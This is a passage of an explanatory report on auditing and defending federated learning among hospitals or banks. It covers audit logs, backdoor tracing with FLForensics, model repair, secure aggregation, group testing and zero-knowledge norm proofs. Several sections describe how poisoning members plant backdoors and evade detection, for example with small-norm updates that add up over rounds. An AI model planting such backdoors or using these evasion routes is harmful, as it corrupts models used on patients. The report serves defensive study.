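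The server could instead set a separate alarm threshold for each hospital, based on its early rounds. That protects honest outliers, but if a hospital poisons from the first round, the server will treat its poisoned updates as normal. It is therefore better to treat the statistics as a reason to ask questions. After repeated alarms, the federation could temporarily cap the hospital's weight and have someone examine its labels and software. An honest hospital should be able to show easily that its patient mix is different.

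### What to record, and who may read it

To attribute harm months later, an investigator needs to know which update each silo sent, which model it started from and what the server did with it. Chowdhury, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *RollupFL*, propose a record for each update:

$$e_k^t = \big(k,\ t,\ \text{time},\ h(\Delta_k^t),\ \pi_k^t\big)$$

Here $k$ identifies the silo, $t$ is the round, $h(\Delta_k^t)$ is a hash of the update and $\pi_k^t$ is proof of its origin, such as the silo's signature. At the end of the round the server links the set of records $A_t$ to the new model:

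$$H_t = H\big(H_{t-1}\,\Vert\, h(A_t)\,\Vert\, h(w_{t+1})\big)$$

The symbol $\Vert$ means that the server joins the items before hashing them. Because the server computes $H_t$ from $H_{t-1}$, changing a record from round 12 would change every later value in the chain.

A hash shows whether a stored update is the original, but nobody can reconstruct the update from it, so the federation has to keep at least some complete updates and models to trace an attack. It should also record the aggregation rule, since the same update can have very different effects under FedAvg and the median, as well as each silo's weight, the program version, and every alarm or rejection.

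Data provenance is the history of where the records and labels came from and who changed them. If six of ten hospitals looked suspicious and all six had used the same labelling company, an investigator could use this history to trace the problem to the company. Each hospital can keep the history itself and send the federation only a signed commitment, which is a hash of the file combined with a secret random number. The random number stops others from testing guesses about the contents against the hash. The commitment would reveal later changes to the file, but not whether the labels were correct to begin with.

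Complete updates need more protection than hashes because they can reveal information about patients. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that storing updates creates an extra privacy risk if someone breaks into the server after training. Access could reasonably be divided as follows.

| Record | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Hashes, signatures, model versions and aggregation settings | All members |
| Alarm scores | The silo concerned and the auditor |
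| Complete updates, in encrypted storage | The auditor, once an agreed number of members approve |
| Data provenance, kept at the hospital | The auditor, on the hospital's premises |

The federation should keep the records for at least as long as any member uses the model, because a backdoor may go undetected for years after training.

### A server log or a shared ledger

If the server keeps the only log, whoever controls the server can rewrite it and recompute all the hashes. A shared ledger prevents this. Chowdhury and colleagues compared the two kinds of log with 50 simulated clients learning to recognise handwritten digits over 20 rounds, and the server chose 20 clients per round. The table gives the delay under FedAvg and the accountability scores when 30% of clients were malicious.

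| | No audit | Server log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per round | 44 ms | 50 ms | 137 ms |
| Malicious clients identified | – | 65% | 95% |
| Tamper detection | – | 58% | 92% |

The delay hardly matters for hospitals, because a single round of training may take hours and, at the measured rate, the ledger would add about nine seconds to 100 rounds. Neither form of audit changed the model's accuracy noticeably or made attacks less successful. Chowdhury and colleagues stress that an audit record does not block a bad update.

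The difference in accountability is harder to interpret. A signature proves who sent an update, but both designs already assume that the server can link updates to clients. An auditor still has to examine an update's contents to decide whether it was malicious, and the contents are the same in both designs. The paper also defines tamper detection as the share of malicious updates that the auditor finds, although a poisoned update with a valid signature has not been tampered with. The scores therefore do not show that a ledger would make a malicious hospital easier to recognise.

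The comparison also changes two things at once, because the ledger version has client signatures and the log version does not. A signed log would be a useful middle option. The server would send $H_t$ to all ten hospitals after each round, and each would keep a copy. If the server later rewrote the log, its chain would no longer match the hospitals' copies. Since $H_t$ includes a hash of the new model, hospitals would also notice if the server had sent them different versions. Each hospital should get a signed receipt for its update, so that the server cannot drop the update and deny having received it.

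Chowdhury and colleagues found that the ledger's delay comes mainly from writing to it, not from signing, so this middle option should be nearly as fast as a plain log. A ledger makes more sense if the members cannot agree on an operator or do not trust one another to keep copies, though it would not help against a stolen key.

### Tracing a backdoor to a silo

Suppose a released model labels an obvious case of pneumonia as healthy, and a radiologist notices a bright square in the image. Jia and colleagues developed FLForensics to trace such an error to the clients that caused it. The server saves the model and all updates at regular checkpoints during training. It then calculates how much each client's updates pushed the model toward the wrong answer:

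$$s_k = -\sum_{t\in\Omega}\alpha_t\,\nabla \ell(x,y;w_t)^{\top}\Delta_k^t$$

In this formula, $\Omega$ is the set of checkpoints, $\alpha_t$ is the server's step size, $x$ is the suspicious image and $y$ is the wrong answer, "healthy". The loss $\ell$ is low when the model outputs that answer. A high score $s_k$ means client $k$'s updates lowered the loss, making the error more likely.

An honest screening clinic can also get a high score. Most of its X-rays show healthy lungs, so its updates make the model more likely to answer "healthy" for any image. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, $s'_k$, for the same answer on an image without the trigger, which can be random noise. The clinic should score high on both images, while the attacker should score high mainly on the suspicious one. The method groups clients with similar pairs of scores and labels the groups with a low ratio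 of $s'$ to $s$ as malicious.

Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics against three attacks on five datasets, with 20% of clients malicious. It wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of honest clients and missed at most 12.5% of malicious ones. On CIFAR-10, it classified every client correctly under two of the attacks. Without the extra score, it would have wrongly flagged ten of the 80 honest clients on that dataset.

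Attackers could avoid detection only by weakening their attack. When they attacked in a random fifth of rounds, FLForensics missed 35% of the attackers, but the backdoor worked on only 20% of triggered images, compared with 68% when they attacked in every round. The method also works when clients poison only their data, because it measures the effect of their updates regardless of how they produced them. It cannot show whether a hospital's poisoning came from a dishonest manager, an employee or an intruder.

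The storage needed depends on the size of the model. For a small image model, 150 checkpoints with 100 clients took 15.22 gigabytes. For ten silos training all parameters of a 7-billion-parameter language model at four bytes each, the same number of checkpoints would take about 46 terabytes. If the silos instead trained LoRA adapters of 13 to 416 megabytes, the checkpoints would take 21 to 690 gigabytes. A federation can save fewer checkpoints, but in one test FLForensics wrongly accused 3.8% of honest clients with ten checkpoints and made no errors with 50.

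Nobody has shown that the method works with ten silos. The smallest test had 40 clients, eight of them malicious, and the researchers had to duplicate every client's scores to make the grouping work. A single malicious silo would have no group, so the published rule might have no threshold for judging it. An investigator could still compare ten pairs of scores by eye, but the error rates from the experiments would not apply.

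The investigator also has to start with an error the attack caused, because tracing an ordinary one can lead to an innocent silo. An added test recognised 96% of errors caused by an attack and 98% of ordinary ones. At that rate, it would wrongly attribute about 20 of every 1,000 ordinary errors to an attack. FLForensics does not work for untargeted poisoning, where the errors an attacker causes look like any others.

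### Removing the damage

Excluding the poisoning member does not repair the model. *FedTrident* (2026) explains that honest members start their next updates from each poisoned model, so the damage spreads into their contributions.

The most reliable repair is to return to a version from before the attack and retrain without the malicious silo. If that silo turned malicious at round 60 of 100, the federation loses 40 rounds. If nobody can establish when the attack began, the federation has to retrain from the beginning. In one test by Jia and colleagues, retraining without the clients that FLForensics had accused cut a backdoor's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6% and raised accuracy from 81.9% to 82.8%. FLForensics had missed 10% of the malicious clients, so these took part in the retraining.

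*FedTrident* describes an approximation that needs less storage. The server keeps a running sum of each client's updates and subtracts the culprit's average contribution at the end. For ten silos over 100 rounds, it stores ten sums instead of 1,000 separate updates. But the subtraction does not remove the indirect damage to honest updates, and a sum cannot show when an attack began. The method also omits a correction for the smaller number of members, which the paper treats as negligible when there are many. Removing one of ten hospitals requires a correction factor of 10/9, or about 1.11, and removing one of four requires about 1.33.

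Other methods combine a quick repair with further training. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces FAUN, which averages each culprit's last ten updates and uses a small clean dataset to find the most harmful change close to that average. The server subtracts this change from the model over ten rounds while the honest clients keep training. They then continue training without the subtraction.

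In the main experiment, the federation trained on handwritten digits for 200 rounds with 20 clients, six of them malicious. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 70.4%, and in a separate run a backdoor worked 99.8% of the time. The table shows the results after the six malicious clients were removed.

| Method | Accuracy after untargeted attack | Backdoor success | Accuracy after backdoor attack | Time in seconds |
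|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 97.8% | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 |
| FAUN | 96.3% | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 |
| Crab | 93.6% | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338–376 |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744–790 |

FedEraser and Crab use stored updates to guide retraining, and *FedRecover* (2022) uses them to estimate the updates that clients would send. All three took 200 rounds, compared with 50 for FAUN. If hospitals complete one round per night, FAUN would take 150 fewer nights than full retraining. On CIFAR-10, FAUN raised accuracy from 31.3% to 82.2% after the untargeted attack, while full retraining reached 84.5%.

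FAUN may work less well against a backdoor an attacker planted early. In the language-model experiments by Zhao, Hu and Liu, the backdoor part of an update faded once the model had learned the trigger, so a culprit's last ten updates might contain little of it. FAUN also assumes that the federation has identified every culprit. *FedRecover* leaves open how well recovery would work against an attacker who plans for detection and repair from the start.

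*FedUP* (2025) needs less stored information because it prunes the model on the server using only the weights from the last round before the repair. *PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the stored models private while the remaining participants use them to rebuild the shared model. For a small federation, full retraining is still the safest choice when time allows. The federation can use a faster repair in the meantime, provided it tests the repaired model with the known trigger. If the trigger is unknown, good accuracy is only weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

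### Gaps in the evidence

Research on auditing is much less developed than research on attacks. In *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom (2026) began with about 120 works and compared defences by the evidence they leave. They asked whether anyone could observe an attack, link it to a particular party, check the aggregation, detect changes to the record and reconstruct what happened, and what resources this required.

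They found no type of defence that handles uneven data, hidden updates, a dishonest server and colluding members all at once. They also found no standard benchmark for forensic work, and much of the poisoning research relies on small image collections such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The *RollupFL* scores and the comparison of repair methods both come from MNIST.

Mohammed and colleagues rate each type of defence as low, medium or high based on their own judgement, not on measurements. For example, they rate cryptographic verification "high" for uneven data, although such proofs cannot distinguish unusual patients from false labels. The ratings are more useful for deciding what to ask a supplier than for ranking defences.

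The lack of tracing experiments with ten silos is a serious gap for a small federation. There is also little evidence on what happens after an alarm, such as how often inspecting a hospital's labels would clear an honest member or find a real attack.

### What law and official guidance ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex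 I.

An X-ray model that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date. Annex III includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so a shared fraud model may not be high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises the duty as including measures against data and model poisoning. The legal text, reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, is less clear about a malicious member. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which covers an intruder in a hospital's computer but may not cover the hospital itself, because the hospital has permission to send updates. The article also uses "model poisoning" for attacks on pre-trained components, so it clearly covers a corrupted starting model, but it is less clear whether it covers a harmful update.

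A federation should not rely on this gap. The same paragraph calls, where appropriate, for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, and does not limit them to attacks by outsiders. It does not require a log, but investigating and resolving an attack would be hard without one. Article 15 also requires resilience to errors and faults, which would include an honest hospital's mislabelled data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats both duties as resilience against disruptions to performance.

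Harmonised technical standards will matter because the Act presumes that a system that conforms to them meets the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, only one had appeared, on quality management, and the others for high-risk systems were still in development. A federation that starts training now therefore has no harmonised standard for poisoning tests.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's report AI 100-2 is voluntary guidance that classifies attacks on machine learning and ways to mitigate them. It covers poisoning by participants in federated learning and warns that attackers can get around robust aggregation. The members could use its terminology in their agreement, but they would have to decide for themselves which records to keep.

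### What a contract can add

Most of these measures work only if the members agree to them in advance. The contract should name the organisation responsible for the finished model, because most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the party that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name. It should also specify which alarms trigger an inspection and how long the accused hospital has to respond.

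Audit rights let an independent expert examine material the server cannot access, including the hospital's labels, training program and access logs. Suppose the expert has a radiologist reread 50 randomly chosen X-rays. If 10% of all labels are false, the sample has a 99.5% chance of including at least one. If 1% are false, the chance is only 39%, so finding a small backdoor would require a larger sample or a search aimed at suspicious records. Honest radiologists also disagree on some images, so a few mismatches would not prove poisoning. Audit rights should also cover suppliers, since a labelling company that serves six members may have no contract with the federation.

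Liability is difficult to assign because a signature proves which key signed an update, but not who used the key or why. The contract can make each member responsible for securing its keys and systems, regardless of intent, and specify who pays for retraining. Heavy penalties could discourage a hospital from reporting an intrusion. Lower liability for members that report promptly would encourage them to do so while the federation can still roll back to a clean version.

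A federation should suspend a member before expelling it, because an alarm may be false and a suspension can be reversed. Excluding one of four equal members removes a quarter of the data and raises each remaining member's weight from 25% to 33%. An expelled member also keeps copies of every model it received. The contract can require it to delete them, but the other members cannot be sure that it has.

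## Can silos be checked when the server must not see their updates?

The server can only partly check silos whose updates it must not see. Cryptography can hide each update and show the server only the sum. The server can still test groups of silos, or require each silo to prove that its hidden update stays within a size limit. Group tests give up some privacy, and a size limit lets through small malicious updates that can add up to a backdoor.

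### What an update gives away

Updates can reveal the records behind them. Suppose a hospital trains a simple model on one X-ray. The model multiplies each pixel by its own parameter, adds up the results and adds one more parameter, the bias. If the answer is off by $e$ and the training step has size $\eta$, the parameter for a pixel of brightness $x_j$ changes by $-\eta e x_j$ and the bias by $-\eta e$. The server can recover each pixel's brightness by dividing the change in its parameter by the change in the bias.

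A real update mixes many training steps on many X-rays, which makes recovery much harder, though it can still be possible. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) cites attacks that infer a participant's data from its update as the reason to hide individual updates from the server.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation hides the updates behind random numbers that disappear in the sum. Each pair of silos agrees on a secret random number for every parameter. One of the two adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. In the notation of *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), slightly adapted, silo $i$ sends

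$$\tilde\Delta_i = \Delta_i + \sum_{j>i} z_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} z_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the number that silos $i$ and $j$ share. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have changes of 0.10, 0.08 and −0.90 for one parameter. A and B share the number 5.00, A and C share −2.30, and B and C share 7.10.

| Hospital | True change | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | +5.00 − 2.30 | 2.80 |
| B | 0.08 | −5.00 + 7.10 | 2.18 |
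| C | −0.90 | +2.30 − 7.10 | −5.70 |
| Sum | −0.72 | 0 | −0.72 |

Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. This makes every masked value equally likely, so a masked value reveals nothing about the true value. For FedAvg, each hospital multiplies its update by its number of X-rays before masking, and the server divides the sum by the total number of X-rays.

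The sum still reveals something about individual updates, especially in a small federation. *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Pejó, Tótth and Biczók, 2020) describes the protection as hiding in a crowd. Hospital A can subtract its own 0.10 from the sum and learn that B and C together sent −0.82. If A and B share their updates with each other, they can calculate C's exactly. In a federation of ten, nine members would have to cooperate to calculate the tenth's update.

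### What the server can no longer check

The server in the example cannot tell that hospital C's update opposes the others. C's masked number looks no more unusual than A's, and three hospitals that each sent −0.24 would have produced the same sum. Without individual updates, the server cannot measure a silo's norm, compare its direction with the others' or find a median, so it cannot use norm bounding, the trimmed mean, Krum or FLTrust in their ordinary form. It also cannot recompute the average without one hospital, or store individual updates to trace a backdoor later.

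Some robust rules can still be applied to hidden updates, but with more overhead. RFA approximates the geometric median through repeated secure aggregation, which takes about three times the communication in every round. Cryptographers have also computed the distances that Multi-Krum needs without revealing the updates, but Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues warn that the distances may leak information.

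Comparisons are the computationally demanding part of checking hidden updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computation on hidden numbers must take the same steps whatever the numbers are, because a shortcut would reveal something about them. Even comparing two numbers therefore takes a lot of computation, and a median needs many comparisons for every parameter.

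Masks also give silos a new way to corrupt the sum. If C adds a different number from the one it agreed with A, the masks no longer cancel and the result is meaningless. The *Keyed Provenance Watermarking* design has each silo prove that it used the agreed masks, so the federation can identify any silo that did not.

### Testing groups of silos

FedGT borrows an idea from medical screening, where a laboratory can mix several blood samples and test the mixture. If the mixture is clean, the laboratory can clear everyone whose blood is in it. FedGT puts the silos into overlapping groups and runs secure aggregation within each group, so the server sees one sum per group.

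Suppose six hospitals form four groups, with each hospital in two of them, and hospital 4 is malicious.

| Group | Hospitals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | Clean |
| B | 1, 4, 5 | Contaminated |
| C | 2, 4, 6 | Contaminated |
| D | 3, 5, 6 | Clean |

Groups A and D clear every hospital except hospital 4. The method works less well with two malicious hospitals. If they are hospitals 1 and 6, all four groups are contaminated and the results do not clear any hospital.

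The four sums also reveal more than one sum would. If the server adds the sums of A and B and subtracts those of C and D, it is left with twice the difference between the updates of hospitals 1 and 6. Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues prove that such a design gives the same privacy as secure aggregation among $r$ silos, where $r$ is the smallest number of silos that any combination of group sums can isolate. In this example $r$ is 2, even though six hospitals take part.

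The proof covers only the group sums, and another sum from the same round can reveal a single hospital's update. Suppose the server excludes hospital 4 and asks for the sum of the other five hospitals' updates from that round. Subtracting group A's sum leaves the sum for hospitals 5 and 6, and subtracting that from group D's sum leaves hospital 3's update alone. The server should therefore use the group round only for testing and wait for new updates before it changes the model.

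To decide whether a group is contaminated, the server tests each group's model on a small set of trusted images. It sorts the groups by accuracy and by how their parameters vary, and it treats the most accurate cluster as clean. Some tests will be wrong, and the results may then contradict one another. FedGT therefore computes a score for each silo:

$$L_i = \log\frac{\Pr(\text{results}\mid i\text{ honest})}{\Pr(\text{results}\mid i\text{ malicious})}$$

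A low score makes silo $i$ a suspect. The calculation assumes that each group test is wrong 5% of the time.

### Fifteen silos, up to five of them malicious

Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues tested the method on 15 silos in eight overlapping groups of four. They ran the group test only once, in the fifth round for the two datasets below. Malicious silos labelled horses as deer in CIFAR-10 photographs, or melanomas as harmless moles in pictures of skin. The table shows how often the final model made the same mistake. Its FedGT results are for the version that balances missed attackers against false accusations.

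| Malicious silos | Horses, no defence | Horses, RFA | Horses, FedGT | Melanomas, no defence | Melanomas, RFA | Melanomas, FedGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 25.9% | 21.7% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 5.7% | 5.4% | 4.4% | 25.4% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| 3 | 17.6% | 11.1% | 4.9% | 30.5% | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 38.4% | 25.2% | 5.3% | 38.7% | 38.5% | 17.7% |

FedGT nearly removed the effect on the photographs, even when a third of the silos were malicious. When only one silo was malicious, there was little effect to remove, because a fifteenth of the data with one false label hardly changed the model.

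The melanoma results overstate how well FedGT works. FedGT did better than a server that knew exactly which silos to exclude, because it also excluded honest silos whose unusual data made the model miss melanomas. Excluding them lowered accuracy averaged over the types of lesion, which with five malicious silos was 54.9% with FedGT and 60.3% with no defence. A second version, which excludes only as many silos as it estimates to be malicious, kept this accuracy at 61.4%, but the model mistook 22.7% of melanomas for moles. About a fifth of the group tests on skin pictures gave the wrong result.

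In exchange, each silo's update was hidden among four instead of 15. The experiment covered only silos that poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol. A single test in the fifth round cannot catch a silo that turns malicious in the sixth, and the design does not stop a silo with altered software from sending different updates to different groups.

### Scoring silos over many rounds

Quality Inference (QI), the method of Pejó and colleagues, needs no special groups. It was designed for phones, where the server selects different participants each round. If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, everyone in it gains a point and everyone in the previous round loses one. If a round makes the model worse, everyone in it loses a point. Over time, participants with bad data should end up with the lowest scores.

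Pejó and colleagues tested this for 100 rounds on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with attackers who reversed their updates. When the server drew two of five participants per round, a single attacker scored 23 to 27 points below the honest average. When it drew five of 25, the gap was 4 to 19 points with one attacker and 3 to 9 points with two. When it drew ten of 100, the gap with one attacker was only 1 to 5 points.

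The original method doesn't help a cross-silo federation, because all members take part in every round and would get the same score. Pejó and colleagues regard QI mainly as a privacy leak, since it exposes whose data are poor, and they recommend full participation as a remedy.

*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) combines FedGT and QI. It regroups the silos every round, as FedGT would, and applies QI's points to comparisons between groups, both within a round and between neighbouring rounds. It was tested with 15 silos over 20 rounds, and the malicious silos shifted all their labels by one category.

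The next table gives the F1 score, which is 1 if the method flags every malicious silo and no honest ones. If there is one malicious silo and the method flags it along with one honest silo, the score is 0.67. The last column gives the score for a simple check that has access to each update and compares its direction with the average.

| Data | Malicious silos | FedGT, one round | FedGT, every round | Combined scheme | Check that sees updates |
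|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, similar | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 3 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| | 7 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Photographs, differing | 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| | 3 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| | 7 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Skin pictures, differing | 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| | 3 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| | 7 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

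Repeated testing clearly helps. In several rows, the combined scheme beat the simple check that sees updates. The scheme uses trusted images at the server, which the simple check lacks, so this result does not show that hiding updates makes detection easier. A server with both the images and the updates should do at least as well as the combined scheme.

Results are mixed for a lone attacker among silos with differing data, the case that matters most to a hospital federation. The score of 0.72 on photographs had a standard deviation of 0.36 over ten repetitions, so the check must have missed the attacker or flagged honest silos in some runs.

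Regrouping also weakens privacy more than a single test does. Late in training, a silo's model barely changes between rounds. Two rounds of eight sums give up to 16 equations for 15 nearly constant models, which may be enough to estimate each one. Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo acknowledge that privacy may deteriorate in this way and leave the design of safer groupings open.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

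A silo can also prove that its update obeys a rule without showing the update. It starts with a commitment, which hides its contents and exposes any later change, like the commitments to data provenance. A common form for a number $x$ is

$$c = xG + oH$$

where $G$ and $H$ are public points on an elliptic curve and $o$ is a secret random number. Adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, so the server can check arithmetic on numbers it cannot see.

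The silo then proves in zero knowledge that the committed update meets the limit and is the same update it masked. The usual limits are on the update's norm and its largest entry. The limit should apply after the silo multiplies the update by its aggregation weight, or a silo could still gain influence by overstating how much data it has.

*RoFL* (2021) built such proofs into secure aggregation. *EIFFeL* (2021) supports any check that a program can express, and the other clients act as verifiers. It trained a model on handwritten digits with 100 clients, 10% of them poisoning, at 2.4 seconds per round. Each client's workload grows with the square of the number of clients, which is a serious obstacle for 1,000 phones but a much smaller one for ten hospitals.

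*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) made the proofs shorter. In its basic version, as in *RoFL*, the server must abandon the round when it detects a cheat, so one malicious silo could keep blocking training. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) removes the cheat's contribution and finishes the sum in three exchanges of messages. Its published settings rely on a committee of 512 clients to decrypt the sum, so ten hospitals could not use the system without changing it.

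Computing time grows roughly in proportion to update length, so the last two rows below extrapolate from the measured rates of *ACORN* and *Armadillo* to larger models.

| Numbers in the update | Computing time per silo and round |
|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 1.1 seconds (*Armadillo*) |
| About 16,000 | 15 seconds (*Armadillo*) |
| 250,000 | Under 80 seconds (*ACORN*) |
| 11 million, a small image network | About 1 to 3 hours |
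| 7 billion, a small language model | About 26 to 74 days |

*Armadillo* reports times for a single processor thread, but a hospital could use many. A federation that trains one round per night could probably complete the proofs for an image model, but for a language model it would have to restrict them to a small adapter. Very large models are outside *Armadillo*'s scope. The *Keyed Provenance Watermarking* design uses a different kind of cryptography that ties the proofs directly to the encrypted updates, which should reduce the overhead.

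### Why a small update can still carry a backdoor

With a norm limit of 1, a malicious hospital among ten equal members can still move the model by 0.1 per round in any direction it chooses. If a backdoor requires a shift of 3 and the honest hospitals have no images with the trigger, the malicious hospital can install it in about 30 rounds. Each of its updates is the same length as an honest one, so all its proofs are valid.

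An update with a small norm can also have a large effect. If an update changes 10,000 parameters by 0.001 each, its norm is 0.1. If the trigger activates all of those parameters at strength 1, the changes add up to a shift of 10 in the model's output. Limiting the largest entry does not help, since every entry is tiny.

Ma and colleagues accept that sophisticated attacks can get past norm limits, but defend them as a lightweight first line of defence. They cite experiments in which a limit at the 90th percentile of honest norms almost stopped attackers who enlarge their updates. Norm limits are useful against such crude attacks, but they failed against the adaptive attacks of Fenaux and colleagues. Proving cryptographically that an update meets the limit does not make the limit stricter.

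### When the members check the server

Secure aggregation also makes it harder for the members to see what the server does. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2026) considers an outside company that runs the server and leaves out some members' updates to save computation or to favour a rival.

Their scheme, published in March 2026, uses a harmless backdoor to check whether the server included a member's update. In each round, one secretly chosen member trains its update to make the model give a certain answer when an image contains a patch of two by two pixels, and enlarges this part of the update so that it survives averaging. When the new model arrives, the member tests it on images with the patch. If the model gives the chosen answer for at least 70% of them, the member concludes that the server included its update. In the experiments, the rate fell to about 10% when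 the server left the update out.

If the server omits a share $\rho$ of the members in each of $k$ rounds, the chance that it omits the checking member at least once is

$$P = 1-(1-\rho)^k$$

If the server omits 10% of members in each of 100 rounds, the formula gives a more than 99.99% chance of discovery, assuming the test itself never fails. The chance is only 10% for omission in a single round and 65% for omission in ten. The formula understates this chance if the server always omits the same hospital, because members take turns checking and that hospital's turn will come within ten rounds. Because the order repeats, members must report their results anonymously or the server will learn whose turn it is.

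The scheme took about a second or less per round, while an existing cryptographic method took between 39 seconds and 32 minutes on the same models. But it works poorly with defences against poisoning. A norm limit would shrink the enlarged signal, and a filter that removes backdoors would make an honest server fail the test. The test also checks only that the server included one update, so a server could add a harmful change of its own and still pass.

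Qin and colleagues rely on later training to erase the signals, and each member finishes by training its own copy on clean data. In their tests without a fresh signal, old triggers stayed below the 70% threshold. A hospital would want a far lower figure before using the model on patients.

Other schemes let the members check the server's sum using a secret random vector. Suppose two hospitals send the updates (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, −0.1), and the members agree on the vector (5, 7). Multiplying each update by the vector entry by entry and adding the products gives 1.9 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so the correct sum, (0.4, 0.1), must give 2.7. If the server returns (0.4, 0.2), the result is 3.4 and the members notice the error. The vector must be kept from the server, which could otherwise add (0.7, −0.5) to the sum without changing the result.

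Older schemes therefore had to keep such information secret from the server, and one disloyal member could defeat them by leaking it. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) also uses these products but removes the need for secrecy. It can also hide the finished model from the server, which would suit banks that hire an outside operator.

A dishonest server can also attack the members' privacy by sending them different models, so that one member's update stands out in the sum. Ma and colleagues suggest that participants compare hashes of the models they received. The signed log that each hospital copies after every round would serve the same purpose.

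### A trusted server that sees the updates

There is a good case for letting a trusted operator see the updates in a small federation under contract. The operator could use a robust aggregation rule, follow each silo over time and trace a backdoor afterwards. Secure aggregation would prevent all three, and in a federation of four hospitals it would hide each hospital's update among only four. Group testing would have limited use there, since any group smaller than the whole federation would have only two or three members.

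The privacy objection is still serious because a federation can retrain a poisoned model but cannot take back patient records that someone has reconstructed. An intruder on the server would find every hospital's updates in one place. The contract can forbid the operator to reconstruct data, but members could not tell if the operator did so on its own computers. Banks have a further worry if one of them runs the server, because it can study its competitors' updates.

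The members do not have to trust the operator with everything. In the design by Lesaignoux and colleagues, the server sees the updates but must prove to the members that it treated them according to the agreed rule. It compares each update $\Delta_i$ with the average direction $v$ and excludes it if the cosine is below a threshold $\theta$. To avoid divisions and square roots, which are costly to prove, it checks the equivalent condition

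$$\langle v,\Delta_i\rangle \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle v,\Delta_i\rangle^2 \ \ge\ \theta^2\,\lVert v\rVert^2\,\lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2$$

The proof reveals neither the updates nor which silos the server excluded. In tests with 20 or 30 clients, up to 40% of them malicious, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points across six attacks with this rule, 2.8 with the median and 4.1 with Krum. The proofs took minutes and hundreds of megabytes at the sizes tested, which Lesaignoux and colleagues consider acceptable for medical imaging. The rule checks only each update's direction and then restores its original size, so it still needs a norm limit. The tests did not include backdoors.

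Another compromise is to hide updates during training but keep them available for an investigation. Each hospital would store its own updates, publish commitments to them, and reveal the updates to an independent auditor after an alarm. This would allow tracing after the alarm but not filtering during training. A malicious hospital might claim to have lost its files, so the contract could treat a missing file as a breach.

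Whether to hide updates from the server depends mainly on whether the members all trust its operator. Hospitals that already store records with the same public data centre add little risk by sending it their updates, and this allows nearly all the checks that secure aggregation prevents. Rival banks may have no operator they all trust, in which case they would do better to hide the updates, require proof that each one is within a norm limit, and test the finished model more thoroughly. If the members trust the server's hardware, a trusted execution environment might let them keep the updates hidden from the operator and still apply the median to them.

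## Can an auditor verify a silo's training across different hardware?

An auditor can check much of a silo's training by rerunning some of the steps on another computer and comparing the results. The comparison has to allow for small rounding differences between processors, so a dishonest silo can make similarly small changes without being detected. Rerunning the steps also cannot reveal false labels.

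### Rerunning a sample of steps

For an auditor to check how the tenth hospital produced its update, the hospital needs a record of each training step that includes the parameters before and after the step, the batch of X-rays and the random seed (the starting value for the program's random choices). The auditor runs the approved program for one step and compares the resulting parameters with the recorded ones. This requires patient records, so the auditor would have to work at the hospital or inside protected hardware there.

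Rerunning everything would roughly double the computing, so the auditor might check only a random sample. If the auditor checks each step with probability $p$ and the silo altered $M$ steps, the chance of checking at least one altered step is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^M$$

| Altered steps | 1% checked | 5% checked | 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% | 99.8% |
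| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

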